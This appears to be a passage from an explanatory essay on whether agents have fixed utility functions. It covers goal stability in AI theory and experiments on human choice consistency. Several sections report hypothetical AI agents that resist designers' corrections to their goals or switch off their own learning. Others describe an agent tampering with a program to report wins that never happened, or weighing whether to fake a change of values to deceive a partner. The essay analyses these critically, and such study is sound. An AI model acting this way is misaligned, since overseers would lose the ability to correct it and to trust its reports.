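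One can't calculate these probabilities directly in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which of the two methods produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier gives a 90% probability that a policy came from optimisation, the score is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

They generated 10,000 of these environments, found optimal policies for half of them and used random policies for the rest. The most informative clue was whether a policy contained actions that lead straight back to the same state. Every state had at least one such action out of four, so a random policy will stay put in at least a quarter of the states on average, whether or not there is a reason to stay. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and could reach more states. This fits the intuition that an agent with a goal will usually go somewhere to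 achieve it.

Xu and Rivera also tried a version of the method on Llama-2-7B, a small open language model from 2023. They trained some copies on maths problems with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others with feedback on a single random token. A classifier using the models' internal activity distinguished the two groups, even for models trained on a different set of maths problems. It placed copies given feedback on ten tokens between the two groups.

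That is a much weaker result than the one from the toy environments. The classifier detected how the training feedback was spread out, which isn't the same as detecting a goal. Nobody used a utility function to predict what the language model would choose. Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary and note that there is no agreed standard of goal-directedness to check it against. A more direct test for language models would be to estimate a utility function from some of a model's choices and see how well it predicts the others.

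## Whether a general agent's goals would stay fixed

A utility function that predicts an agent's choices this year may fail next year if the agent's goals change. According to a well-known argument, a capable agent would prevent such a change because it would judge the change by its current goals.

In the talk that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky illustrated this with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him a murderer. He refuses because he can see that people would die if he took it. He might not regret taking the pill afterwards, but that doesn't count in its favour, because the present Gandhi has to decide.

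Omohundro (2008) made the same argument about machines in *The Basic AI Drives*. He expects advanced AI systems to protect their goals unless their designers explicitly counteract this tendency. A later page on his website, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains the logic with a machine that wants only paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. The machine expects to make 100 paperclips if it stays as it is, or 40 paperclips and 500 thumbtacks if it changes. Its present utility function gives thumbtacks no value, so it compares 100 with 40 and refuses to change.

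The argument that a machine would resist changes to its goals assumes that it already has a fixed utility function by which to judge those changes. It also assumes that the machine can foresee what it would do after a change and can prevent the change. A developer can retrain a model without its consent, so a motive to resist may have no effect.

Foreseeing the effects of self-modification is harder than the Gandhi story suggests. Yudkowsky imagined a program that plays noughts and crosses and wants to replace itself with a new version. It can check every game the new version might play only if the new version is simple enough for it to simulate, which prevents the new version from being much cleverer. We can be confident that a strong chess program will beat us without knowing its moves. A self-improving agent would need similar confidence that its successor will pursue the right goals.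 In 2016 Yudkowsky described this problem as unsolved, even with unlimited computing power.

### Which agents would refuse

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which kinds of agent would keep their utility function. In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, and later steps count for less. With u₁, u₂ and so on for the utilities of successive steps, the total is

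u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a steady utility of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that, measured by the original function, it averages 0.6 per step when it tries to win and would average 0.1 if it no longer cared about chess. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of doing so.

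| Kind of agent | Function it uses to score the future | Does it expect the change to affect its play? | Value of staying the same | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that however a realistic agent chooses to modify itself, it will keep acting optimally by its original utility function in every situation it actually reaches. It may still rewrite its code to run faster, since that does no harm by that function.

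They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because these agents by definition maximise the original utility function with full knowledge of what a change would do. The result is still useful because it shows that intelligence alone doesn't ensure good performance. An agent could plan brilliantly and still be hedonistic or ignorant. Even a realistic chess player might tamper with the chess program to report wins that never happened, because this leaves its utility function unchanged. A realistic agent will also resist if its designers find that they gave it the wrong function and try to correct it.

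### Where a fixed goal would come from

In 2022 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked why anyone expects an advanced AI to have a fixed goal. In the usual picture, a single goal determines which of its abilities the AI uses and when. If an AI that wants paperclips has to play chess, it needs its skill at chess, because wanting paperclips doesn't make it good at the game. On this view, nothing an AI learns from using its abilities can change its goal.

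People have general intelligence without having fixed goals. They use the same abilities for many goals, and they often welcome changes in what they want. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, a child who loves spaceships at eight becomes an engineering student at eighteen and a theoretical physicist at thirty. The Gandhi argument explains why someone with a fixed goal would protect it, but not how they would come to have one. This objection is about whether preferences last, so it applies even to an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom at each moment.

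Yudkowsky had emphasised that a general intelligence can plan across domains. For example, a chess move can help win a game, which helps win a tournament, and the prize money pays for a car to fetch milk. nostalgebraist agreed that people can plan this way, but denied that doing so requires all their plans to serve a single goal. A chess player who plans this way can still take up a new interest, such as sailing, next year.

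Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that goals needn't start out stable. He thinks some process, such as training or the AI modifying itself, will tend to make them stable because agents with stable goals are better at steering the future. He compares an agent whose goals change to several agents fighting over the same resources. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. The human Alice keeps turning on a switch that the werewolf keeps turning off, and both waste effort. Once she is capable enough, the human Alice will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself, or the two could agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise. Both would like Alice's goals to be stable, but they disagree about whose goals to keep.

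This is a good reply because it explains how a fixed goal could arise in an agent that doesn't have one yet. But it works only when the earlier and later goals conflict. The engineering student doesn't want to undo anything the eight-year-old did. Someone who wants to win at chess this afternoon and cook well this evening has no reason to prevent the change either, as long as the first goal ends with the afternoon. Bensinger's argument applies best to agents that care about the distant future, since their present goals compete with every goal they might have later.

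The Gandhi argument can also count against fixing one's goals. A participant in a later forum discussion said they would refuse a pill that turned them into an expected-utility maximiser, because it would destroy most of what they now value. Someone who wants to remain open to persuasion will protect that openness too.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, sided with nostalgebraist on the main point. He expects learning systems to have many values that depend on the situation and develop as new situations come up. He also gave a reason why existing values might favour a change. Suppose someone with ordinary moral values, such as "don't steal" and "be nice", has to choose between charities. These values don't help much, so she considers utilitarianism, which recommends whatever does the most good overall. But some of its implications about stealing conflict with what she already believes.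 She can modify it, use it only for charity, or reject it. Her old values therefore influence how her values change.

Pope therefore thinks something like moral philosophy will be common among learning systems. He also expects that if the parts of a system were intelligent enough, they would make deals, as Ann and Ben did on their committee. So he and Bensinger disagree more about how much of the original variety survives than about whether there is pressure towards consistency.

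### Goals made of learned concepts

An agent may fail to keep its goal even if it tries, because the goal refers to things in the world and the agent's understanding of them improves. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that this makes it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to build an AI that pursues a complex goal in the real world with a fixed utility function.

He asks how someone would write a function that counts paperclips. If it scored only what the AI could see, the AI would have to keep looking at its paperclips, because any out of view would not count. The alternative is to score the AI's internal model of the world, which can include paperclips in the next room. But the programmer would have to know in advance how a very advanced AI will represent paperclips, and the function may stop working when that representation changes. Chess avoids this problem because the board and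 the winning condition stay the same however much the program learns.

Millidge concludes that such an AI will have to learn its utility function from examples, much as it learns everything else. Experience could then change the function. Developers could correct a misunderstanding by supplying better examples, but the function could also drift unintentionally. When the AI plans, its search for the highest score also tends to find cases where the learned function is wrong. Millidge admits that he can't prove his claim.

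An AI could freeze its utility function after learning it. But if its concepts kept changing, the frozen function would gradually stop matching them. The AI could freeze its concepts too, but that would make it worse at understanding the world, and so worse at achieving its goal.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to solve the problem by translation. His first example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. The agent still has its old utility function, but the function doesn't apply to anything in its new model of the world.

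His method looks for the best match between the agent's old and new models. The match gives, for each new state, the probability that each old state is its counterpart. With a good match, either model can simulate the other, predicting the same observations and the same effects of actions. The agent then values a new state by averaging the utilities of its old counterparts, weighted by those probabilities.

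de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It discovers that the corridor has five places. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. A computer search matched the two ends with the two ends, and the new middle place about equally with the two old places in the middle. The translated function gave 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, as most people would expect.

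Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left. The same translation assigns a value of 1 to the second place and about 0.5 to the third. The original goal could only be met or not met, but the translated goal can be partly met, and nothing in the original shows whether this is right. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models. An agent might also find nothing that corresponds to its goal. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants to maximise the number of souls in heaven and then concludes that heaven doesn't exist.

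The argument for fixed goals has a gap. To compare 100 paperclips with 40, a machine must be able to identify paperclips. If its new model of the world contains nothing that clearly corresponds to a paperclip, it must first translate its goal, and its old utility function doesn't specify which translation to use.

### When a change of goals pays

Even a realistic agent with perfect foresight may choose to change its utility function. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips can make 100 of them alone, or 160 with Alice's wire. The machine promises that if Alice hands over the wire, it will use some of it to build her a fence, which would leave enough for 120 paperclips in total. But once it has the wire, it will do better by breaking the promise and making 160. Alice foresees this and keeps her wire, so the machine makes only 100.

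According to Miller and colleagues, the machine can solve this problem by changing its utility function so that breaking a promise to Alice would be very bad for it. If she can see that the change is real, she hands over the wire and gets her fence. The machine makes 120 paperclips, which is better than 100 by its old function, so it accepts the change.

One might ask why the machine doesn't keep its old function and just behave as if it had the new one. It can't do so credibly, because Alice is responding to what it will want after it has the wire. It would prefer to deceive her if it could. Suppose a fake change would earn it 160 paperclips if she believed it, but only 60 if she saw through it and took back some supplies. With a probability q of success, faking is worth

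160q + 60(1 − q) = 60 + 100q,

which is more than 120 only if q is above 0.6. The more clearly Alice can observe the machine's utility function, the more reason it has to change it in earnest.

Miller and colleagues list three conditions that they expect to hold in most cases where an agent changes its own utility function. The agent must expect the change to serve its old function better, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has little reason to change its function. Omohundro had already made an exception for threats, since an agent that visibly wants revenge can deter an attacker. *Rational agents have universal drives* describes a very poor system that might accept money to adopt a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system that might give up some of its goals to avoid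 destruction.

A series of such changes can leave an agent with goals it would have rejected at the start. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. So that they can trust each other, both change their utility functions to weight the two products equally. Later they meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, under their new functions, the thumbtacks they would gain outweigh the paperclips they would lose. The original paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although it accepted each change willingly.

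The agent could have prevented this by adding a clause to the first change, committing it to reject any later change that was worse by its original utility function. But an ally might then trust it less, because the old goal would still have some influence over the new one. A realistic agent will judge every change by its current utility function, as the argument for fixed goals claims, but after several changes its goals may not resemble the ones it started with.

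### Absorbing change into a larger function

A defender of a single fixed utility function can reply that these agents never changed their real goal. Miller and colleagues give a simple case where this is correct. Suppose an agent wants X if a mathematical conjecture is false and Y if it is true. When someone proves the conjecture, the agent switches from pursuing X to pursuing Y, but its utility function stays the same because it already covered both possibilities.

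Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal for agents that learn what to value extends this to uncertainty about what is valuable. The agent considers several candidate utility functions, gives each a probability based on the evidence, and chooses the action with the highest average score:

value of an outcome = P(U₁) × U₁(outcome) + P(U₂) × U₂(outcome) + …

The probabilities change as the agent learns, but the rule for combining them with the candidate functions stays the same.

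Suppose a robot has to paint its owner's house either blue or green. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner wants blue. The right colour scores 100 points, the wrong one scores 0, and asking the owner subtracts 5 points. If the robot paints the house blue without asking, its expected score is 60. If it asks, it will learn the right colour and score 100 − 5 = 95. So it asks, and if the owner says green, it paints the house green.

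Now suppose another robot starts with the same probabilities but treats the averages as its actual utility function, so that a blue house is worth 60 and a green one 40. Learning the owner's wishes would replace this function with a different one. Judged by the function it has now, asking leads to a blue house with a probability of 0.6 and a green one with a probability of 0.4, for a value of

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 − 5 = 47.

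Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

A robot will behave differently depending on whether a larger utility function covers the change in its goals. If the function covers the change, the robot will seek out the information that changes its behaviour. If it doesn't, the robot will avoid the information or switch off its own learning. Even a robot that seeks out this information will protect the rule that connects evidence to its values. If its designers made a mistake in that rule, it may resist their correction as firmly as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

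One could also give an agent a goal about how its goals should change, which Goertzel (2024) calls a "metagoal" in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. He doubts that locking part of an AI would work, because the adaptable parts would end up bypassing the locked one. Some of his metagoals guide an AI towards goals that no longer change much. They rely on a theorem that if each round of revision brings any two possible goal systems closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeated rounds lead to the same final system from any starting point. With a factor of one half, a system 8 units from the endpoint will be at most 4 away after one round, then 2, then 1. Goertzel only sketches his proofs and doesn't expect a complete solution.

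His other metagoals only limit the pace of change, which rules out sudden reversals but doesn't preserve the original goals. If an agent replaces 1% of its remaining original goals every year, about half will be gone after 69 years, since 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5. In the most flexible versions, the metagoal and the measure of what counts as gradual may change too. Knowing the metagoal then helps us less and less to predict what the agent will eventually want.

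The weakest way to absorb a change of goals into a fixed utility function is to add it after the agent has changed. If a woman takes up sailing at forty, one can always claim that she had a lifelong utility function that valued sailing from forty onwards. This claim is as empty as the functions over whole histories that fit any behaviour. The function is informative only if we can use it to predict which evidence or events would change her behaviour, and whether she would seek, accept or resist them. Someone who wants to try many sports and keep the one she enjoys most will book a sailing lesson, but someone who values sailing only from forty onwards has no reason to book one at thirty-nine unless it would help her later.

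Values that depend on context are a harder case. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolution gave organisms many separate ways of telling good from bad that arose at different times and respond to different contexts, so no single utility function could calculate the overall value of an outcome. A utility function can include the context, just as the value of a draw can depend on the tournament, so dependence on context alone doesn't rule one out. But it also has to compare outcomes across contexts. Suppose an animal prefers food to rest when it is hungry and rest to food when it is tired. These preferences don't determine whether it would rather be hungry with food or tired with a place to rest. If nothing in its behaviour determines this either, anyone writing a utility function that covers both contexts has to make up the answer.

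The paperclip machine that made a deal with Alice shows that absorption can also succeed at one level and fail at another. We would predict from its original function that it will accept the change, because the whole plan yields 120 paperclips instead of 100. But we would also predict that it will break its promise once it has the wire, and it keeps it. The original function therefore explains the plan the machine adopted at the start, but we need another function to predict each choice.

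### Choosing for a future self

People often have to make decisions that will change what they value. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that a person facing such a decision should choose the option with the highest weighted average of her past, present and future selves' utilities, with some weight given to each.

Suppose a woman who lives in a city is thinking of moving to a remote farm. She now values city life at 80 and farm life at 50. If she stays, she will still value the city at 80. If she moves, she will come to love the farm and value it at 90. Let w be the weight of her present self, and leave her past selves out. The city is then worth 80 and the farm is worth

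50w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 40w.

She should move if w is below a quarter. If only her present values count (w = 1), she stays for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

The calculation assumes that her future self's 90 is on the same scale as her present 80. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the zero and unit of each self's utility scale are arbitrary. The result depends just as much on the weight given to each self. If Gandhi gave nearly all the weight to his future self, he would have to take the pill whenever the murderer he became would be satisfied enough with his life. Most people would want to give less weight to a future self whose values they find abhorrent.

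It also matters whether the weights change. If the woman always gives extra weight to whichever self is making the decision, she will follow a different function in ten years and may abandon plans she makes today. If she fixes a weight for each stage of her life and never revises it, she can follow one function throughout, even though her tastes change. But at fifty she would still have to give her twenty-year-old self the same weight as before, however foolish she had come to find that self.

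## How people act as if they had utility functions within limits

People's goals change over an afternoon as well as over a lifetime. chaosmage relied on this in suggesting that an AGI could adopt a utility function temporarily, as a chess player does. The suggestion rests on the claims that a person's choices fit a utility function well within a task, a budget or a game, and that no single function fits across all of them. Either claim could be false, since people's choices might be erratic even within a task, or one function might predict how someone plays chess, insures a house and chooses a job.

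### Choices on a budget line

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested the first claim on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 online rounds, participants chose a position on a line, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. Each account was equally likely to count, and the points in the other were lost. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid €0.25 for each point in the account that counted. On one line in the instructions, a participant could choose 20 blue points and 41 red, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. Getting one more red point therefore meant giving up about one and a half blue ones, and this rate varied between rounds.

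For an example of an inconsistent pair of choices, suppose a woman has 100 tokens to spend on points in each of two rounds.

| Round | Price of a blue point | Price of a red point | Her choice | Cost of her other choice at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 blue, 40 red | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 blue, 20 red | 80 |

In round 1 she could have had her round 2 choice, 40 blue and 20 red, with 20 tokens left over for more points, so she seems to prefer her round 1 choice. But in round 2 she could have had her round 1 choice with 20 tokens left over, and she turned it down. No utility function that ranks more points above fewer fits both choices.

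The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a set of such choices contains no contradictions of this kind, including longer chains of them, some utility function fits them all. This function ranks ways of dividing the points, but Choi and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to rank them by expected utility. Passing the test therefore requires less than satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

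Hardly anyone is perfectly consistent over many choices, so Afriat devised an index of how close a person comes. It is found by shrinking all the budgets by the same fraction until the contradictions disappear. With 80 tokens instead of 100, the woman in the example would have used up her whole budget on her other choice, so the contradiction disappears and her score is 0.8. A score of 1 means the budgets don't need to shrink.

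The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who picked points at random, and these averaged 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, but only about 5% of the simulated ones did. About 23% of the real participants never contradicted themselves, and 45% scored above 0.95, which economists sometimes treat as close enough to consistent. In an earlier laboratory version with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though 50 rounds gave them twice as many chances to contradict themselves.

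People can score well even when their choices aren't sensible. Someone who puts every point in the blue account scores a perfect 1 because she maximises her blue points, but she often pays a high price for them when red points would have been just as likely to count. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the colours and prices swapped, which should make no difference to someone who cares only about money. With these added, the average score fell to 0.733. So most people's choices fit a utility function much more closely than chance would produce, though for some people it is a function that few would defend.

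Participants with high incomes or more education also scored higher on consistency on average, as did men and younger people, though the gaps were only two to five percentage points. Households whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other differences. This is a correlation, but it suggests that people have some general skill at being consistent that carries over from one domain to another, though they could still use a different utility function in each.

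### Preferences that go round in a circle

A narrow task doesn't guarantee a good fit. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, constructed five gambles to produce circular choices:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

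The cards stated the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The discs for neighbouring gambles look almost the same, so a person is tempted to take the bigger prize. The discs for a and e are obviously different, so a person is tempted to take the likelier win. Someone who does both will prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

Tversky invited 18 Harvard students to a first session and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times between every pair of options. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight had at least one circular preference, and for five of them the result was significant by Tversky's test. When asked how he had chosen, another student described this rule, though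 he didn't think it would lead to circles.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) write in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that the conclusion remained controversial because of how Tversky had analysed the data. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, explain the difficulty with a student who lets his adviser choose where to meet. She picks the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, and she picks the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, just as often. She looks irrational, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her preferences are transitive on any given day.

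A story like this can't excuse every pattern. Suppose another adviser takes A over B on 90% of occasions and B over C on 90%. Both must be true on at least 80% of occasions, and on those he must also prefer A to C. If he takes A over C only 70% of the time, no timetable will explain it. In general, if his preferences are in order on each occasion,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The first adviser's sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is allowed. The second's is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is too high. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's eight students against this condition, only one broke it by more than chance could explain. They also repeated the experiment with 18 people not selected in advance, using Tversky's gambles with updated prizes and two new sets. One person broke the condition significantly, in two of the three sets. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found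 that few people's choices fit any rule of the type Tversky had proposed.

Circular preferences therefore seem to be much rarer than the original experiment suggests. But this defence of transitivity keeps people's preferences in order at each moment only by letting their ranking change between moments. Anyone with the adviser's timetable could predict her choices, because she follows one unchanging rule, but nobody has a similar timetable for predicting how the students would choose between gambles.

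### Two bets on the same page

Caution about small bets is hard to reconcile with a single utility function for money. In the Dutch experiment no round could pay more than €25, yet many people gave up expected winnings to make their payoff safer. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 where this leads if someone judges every bet by its effect on her total wealth. Suppose she turns down a coin flip that would lose her $100 or win her $110, and would do so however rich she was. Then the $110 must be worth less to her than the $100. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, a dollar must lose at least a eleventh of its value every time she becomes $210 richer. With $21,000 more, it would be worth at most

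(10/11)^100 ≈ 0.00007

of what it is worth now. Such a person would refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum whatever. Since nobody is that cautious, people who refuse small bets must be judging them by something other than their total wealth.

People may be using narrow bracketing, which means judging each bet on its own. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, demonstrated this by giving 150 students two decisions together and asking them to read both before answering either.

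| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| Second | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

73% of people chose both A and D, and only 3% chose both B and C. Combined, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 − $240 = $760. B and C give a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 − $750 = $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The odds are the same, but B and C are $10 better in both cases. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two combinations already added up, all 86 chose B and C.

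A single utility function can produce the mistake if people apply it to each decision separately. Suppose a gain of x dollars is worth √x, and a loss of x dollars is worth −√x. In the first decision, the sure $240 (A) is worth about 15.5 and the gamble (B) is worth ¼ × √1,000 ≈ 7.9. In the second, the sure loss of $750 (C) is worth about −27.4 and the gamble (D) is worth −¾ × √1,000 ≈ −23.7. Someone with this function therefore chooses A and D. If she applied it to the combined outcomes instead, she would prefer B and C, which together score about −16.6, to A and D, which score about −16.8.

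In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the experiment in London for real money, with prizes in pounds set at one hundredth of the original amounts. They presented the choice to one group as two decisions and to another as a single choice between the four combinations.

| Presentation | A and C | A and D | B and C | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions (53 people) | 21% | 28% | 11% | 40% |
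| One combined decision (45 people) | 11% | 0% | 38% | 51% |

A minority made the mistake when the stakes were real but small. In a survey of the general American population with large hypothetical sums, 66% chose A and D when they saw two separate decisions, and 6% did when they saw the combinations. Bracketing doesn't explain every such choice. In another of the survey's examples, 29% picked the inferior combination even when the outcomes had already been added up for them, and Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for this.

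They also proved that the trap doesn't depend on people's special attitude to losses. Someone might take a sure £400 over a coin flip for £1,000 or nothing, and also take a coin flip between losing £1,000 and losing nothing over a sure loss of £550. Each choice seems reasonable, but together they give her a coin flip between gaining £400 and losing £600. The opposite choices would have given her one between gaining £450 and losing £550. She gave up £100 of expected winnings to avoid a risk in one decision, then took on the same risk in the other to save an expected £50.

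A person who brackets narrowly can make this mistake whenever her caution differs between ranges of money. The exception is someone whose bets are utility independent of her other income, meaning that adding a fixed sum to every outcome never changes her choice. Few economists think people's preferences are like that. So someone can follow a good utility function within each decision and still do worse overall than she could have, by any standard that values money.

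### How long is a taxi driver's day?

In the laboratory the experimenter separates the decisions, but outside it people have to do this themselves. Economists have argued for decades about where taxi drivers separate one decision from the next. Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) found in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* that drivers who could choose how long to work each day tended to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. They suggested that many drivers aim for a certain income each day and go home once they reach it.

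This would be an expensive habit. Suppose a driver earns $20 an hour on a slow day and $30 on a busy one.

| Plan | Slow day | Busy day | Earnings for 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at $240 | 12 hours | 8 hours | $480 |
| Same hours every day | 10 hours | 10 hours | $500 |
| Work longer on busy days | 8 hours | 12 hours | $520 |

If a driver aims to earn $240 a day, a utility function that gives little value to money above that amount easily describes the driver's choices on a single day. Using the same function over a week leads to bad choices, because it values each day's earnings without regard to other days.

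Farber (2015), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, returned to the question with records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. Most drivers worked longer when earnings were higher, even when the increase was unexpected. New drivers who responded less to earnings were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed got better at working more when earnings were high. The earlier study had far less data and a measurement problem. Hourly earnings are income divided by hours, so overstating the length of a shift makes the day look both longer and worse paid. Camerer and colleagues knew this and used other drivers' earnings as a check, but Farber's evidence is stronger. Some drivers may have daily targets, but most seem to look beyond a single day when they decide how long to work. Experience apparently helps people consider more of their decisions together.

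### Goals that players take up and put down

Bets and shifts involve money, which people want before and after the task, but players in a game pursue something they didn't want an hour earlier. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two reasons for doing this. Some people play because they value winning, which he calls achievement play. Others take up the goal of winning because they want the struggle, which he calls striving play. Striving play reverses the usual order of motives, since in most of life we struggle for the sake of the goal.

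A striving player has to really care about winning, because if she doesn't try to win, she won't get the absorbing struggle she came for. Nguyen's clearest examples are what he calls stupid games, such as Twister, in which the players twist themselves into awkward positions on a mat. Falling over is the funny part, but only if everyone was trying to stay up. When the evening ends, the players stop caring who fell.

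We can describe such a player with a utility function for the game, as we did with chess, but it won't explain why she plays. She could win nearly every game by choosing beginners as opponents. Instead she looks for someone who beats her half the time, and then does her best to beat him. A larger function that valued only a good struggle wouldn't explain both choices. If her opponent left his queen undefended early in the game, she would maximize that function by leaving it alone, since taking it would spoil the contest, but most players take the queen.

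A defender of the larger function can answer that playing to win is the best policy for someone who wants good struggles. That may well be true, but the larger function would then explain only why a player adopts the policy, and we would still need the game's function to predict her moves. The same division applies to the paperclip machine that changed its utility function so that it would keep its promise to Alice. Nguyen's account relies on familiar experiences and doesn't measure how completely people switch. Some players sulk after losing because they don't give up the goal of winning as soon as the game ends.

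Sometimes people adopt a simple goal and never give it up. Nguyen calls one way this happens *value capture*. A person whose values are rich and hard to state enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, often a number, and she starts making decisions by the simple version instead. Someone buys a step counter because she wants to be healthy, and ends up caring about the number of steps. A scholar who went into research out of curiosity starts to choose topics by how many citations they will bring.

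Scores are attractive partly because they make life feel more like a game. People can see exactly how they are doing and easily compare themselves with others. But a game ends, and its goal can be arbitrary because nothing else depends on it. The step counter keeps counting, and it measures only one part of health. In chess terms, a person's step count begins as an evaluation function, an estimate of her health. Once her values have been captured, she treats that estimate as the payoff, so she has no reason to correct it.

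Value capture therefore complicates the idea that temporary utility functions are harmless because people can drop them. But Nguyen's examples don't show how common value capture is, and it can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of mind. For example, someone who took up running for her health may simply have come to love racing.

### Can many functions fit anything?

In the comments under chaosmage's post, denimalpaca proposed that people have many utility functions, and that they outgrow some and restart others from time to time. TheAncientGeek objected that nobody could disprove this, because when a person's goals seem to change, she may have switched to another function or her one function may have changed. He compared the extra functions to epicycles, the circles that ancient astronomers added to make a mistaken model fit the planets' motions.

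The woman with the 100 tokens shows how serious the objection is. Her two choices contradict each other only if they come from the same function. If we assign her a different function for each round, they are consistent. In the same way, 25 functions can explain any 25 choices. If we can draw a new boundary wherever two choices conflict, the theory doesn't rule out any set of choices.

We can make the claim testable by specifying the limits before observing the choices, using visible features such as the start and end of a game or what appears on one screen. If the claim is right, a utility function estimated from some of the choices within the limits should predict the others, and moving the limits should change what people choose. The budget experiment fixed its limits in advance by testing all 25 rounds together, and every simulated random chooser made contradictory choices at least once.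 In the London experiment, combining two decisions into one moved the limits, and the inferior choice disappeared. The taxi studies tested the working day as a limit, and Farber's data mostly counted against it.

As with the twitching robot, we can measure in bits how much extra functions add to a description. Suppose someone makes 1,000 choices between two options, 100 in each of ten tasks, and that a separate 50-bit function for each task gets 950 of the choices right in total. The functions take 500 bits and the list of mistakes about 282, which together is well below the 1,000 bits of a plain list of the choices. If we didn't know in advance where one task ended and the next began, recording the nine changes would add about 71 bits, and the description would still be shorter than the list. But a theory with 200 changes would need about 716 bits just to record where they occur. It would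 also have 201 functions to describe, and even at two bits each, they would make it longer than the list.

Limits can sometimes be specified without being visible. The adviser's student could rule out some patterns of choice without knowing her timetable, because no mixture of orderly preferences could produce them. But this test is weak, because it allows most patterns and doesn't predict what she will choose next Monday.

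### One function with errors and limited attention

Another reading of the same experiments is that each person has one utility function but applies it imperfectly. People miscalculate, click in the wrong place, or fail to notice that two decisions belong together. Rabin and Weizsäcker built their statistical model this way, assuming that everyone shares one utility function and that people differ only in whether they apply it to each decision or to the total. They estimated that people made about 89% of the decisions with narrow brackets. Under the shared function, people are cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that giving everyone the same preferences is a strong assumption.

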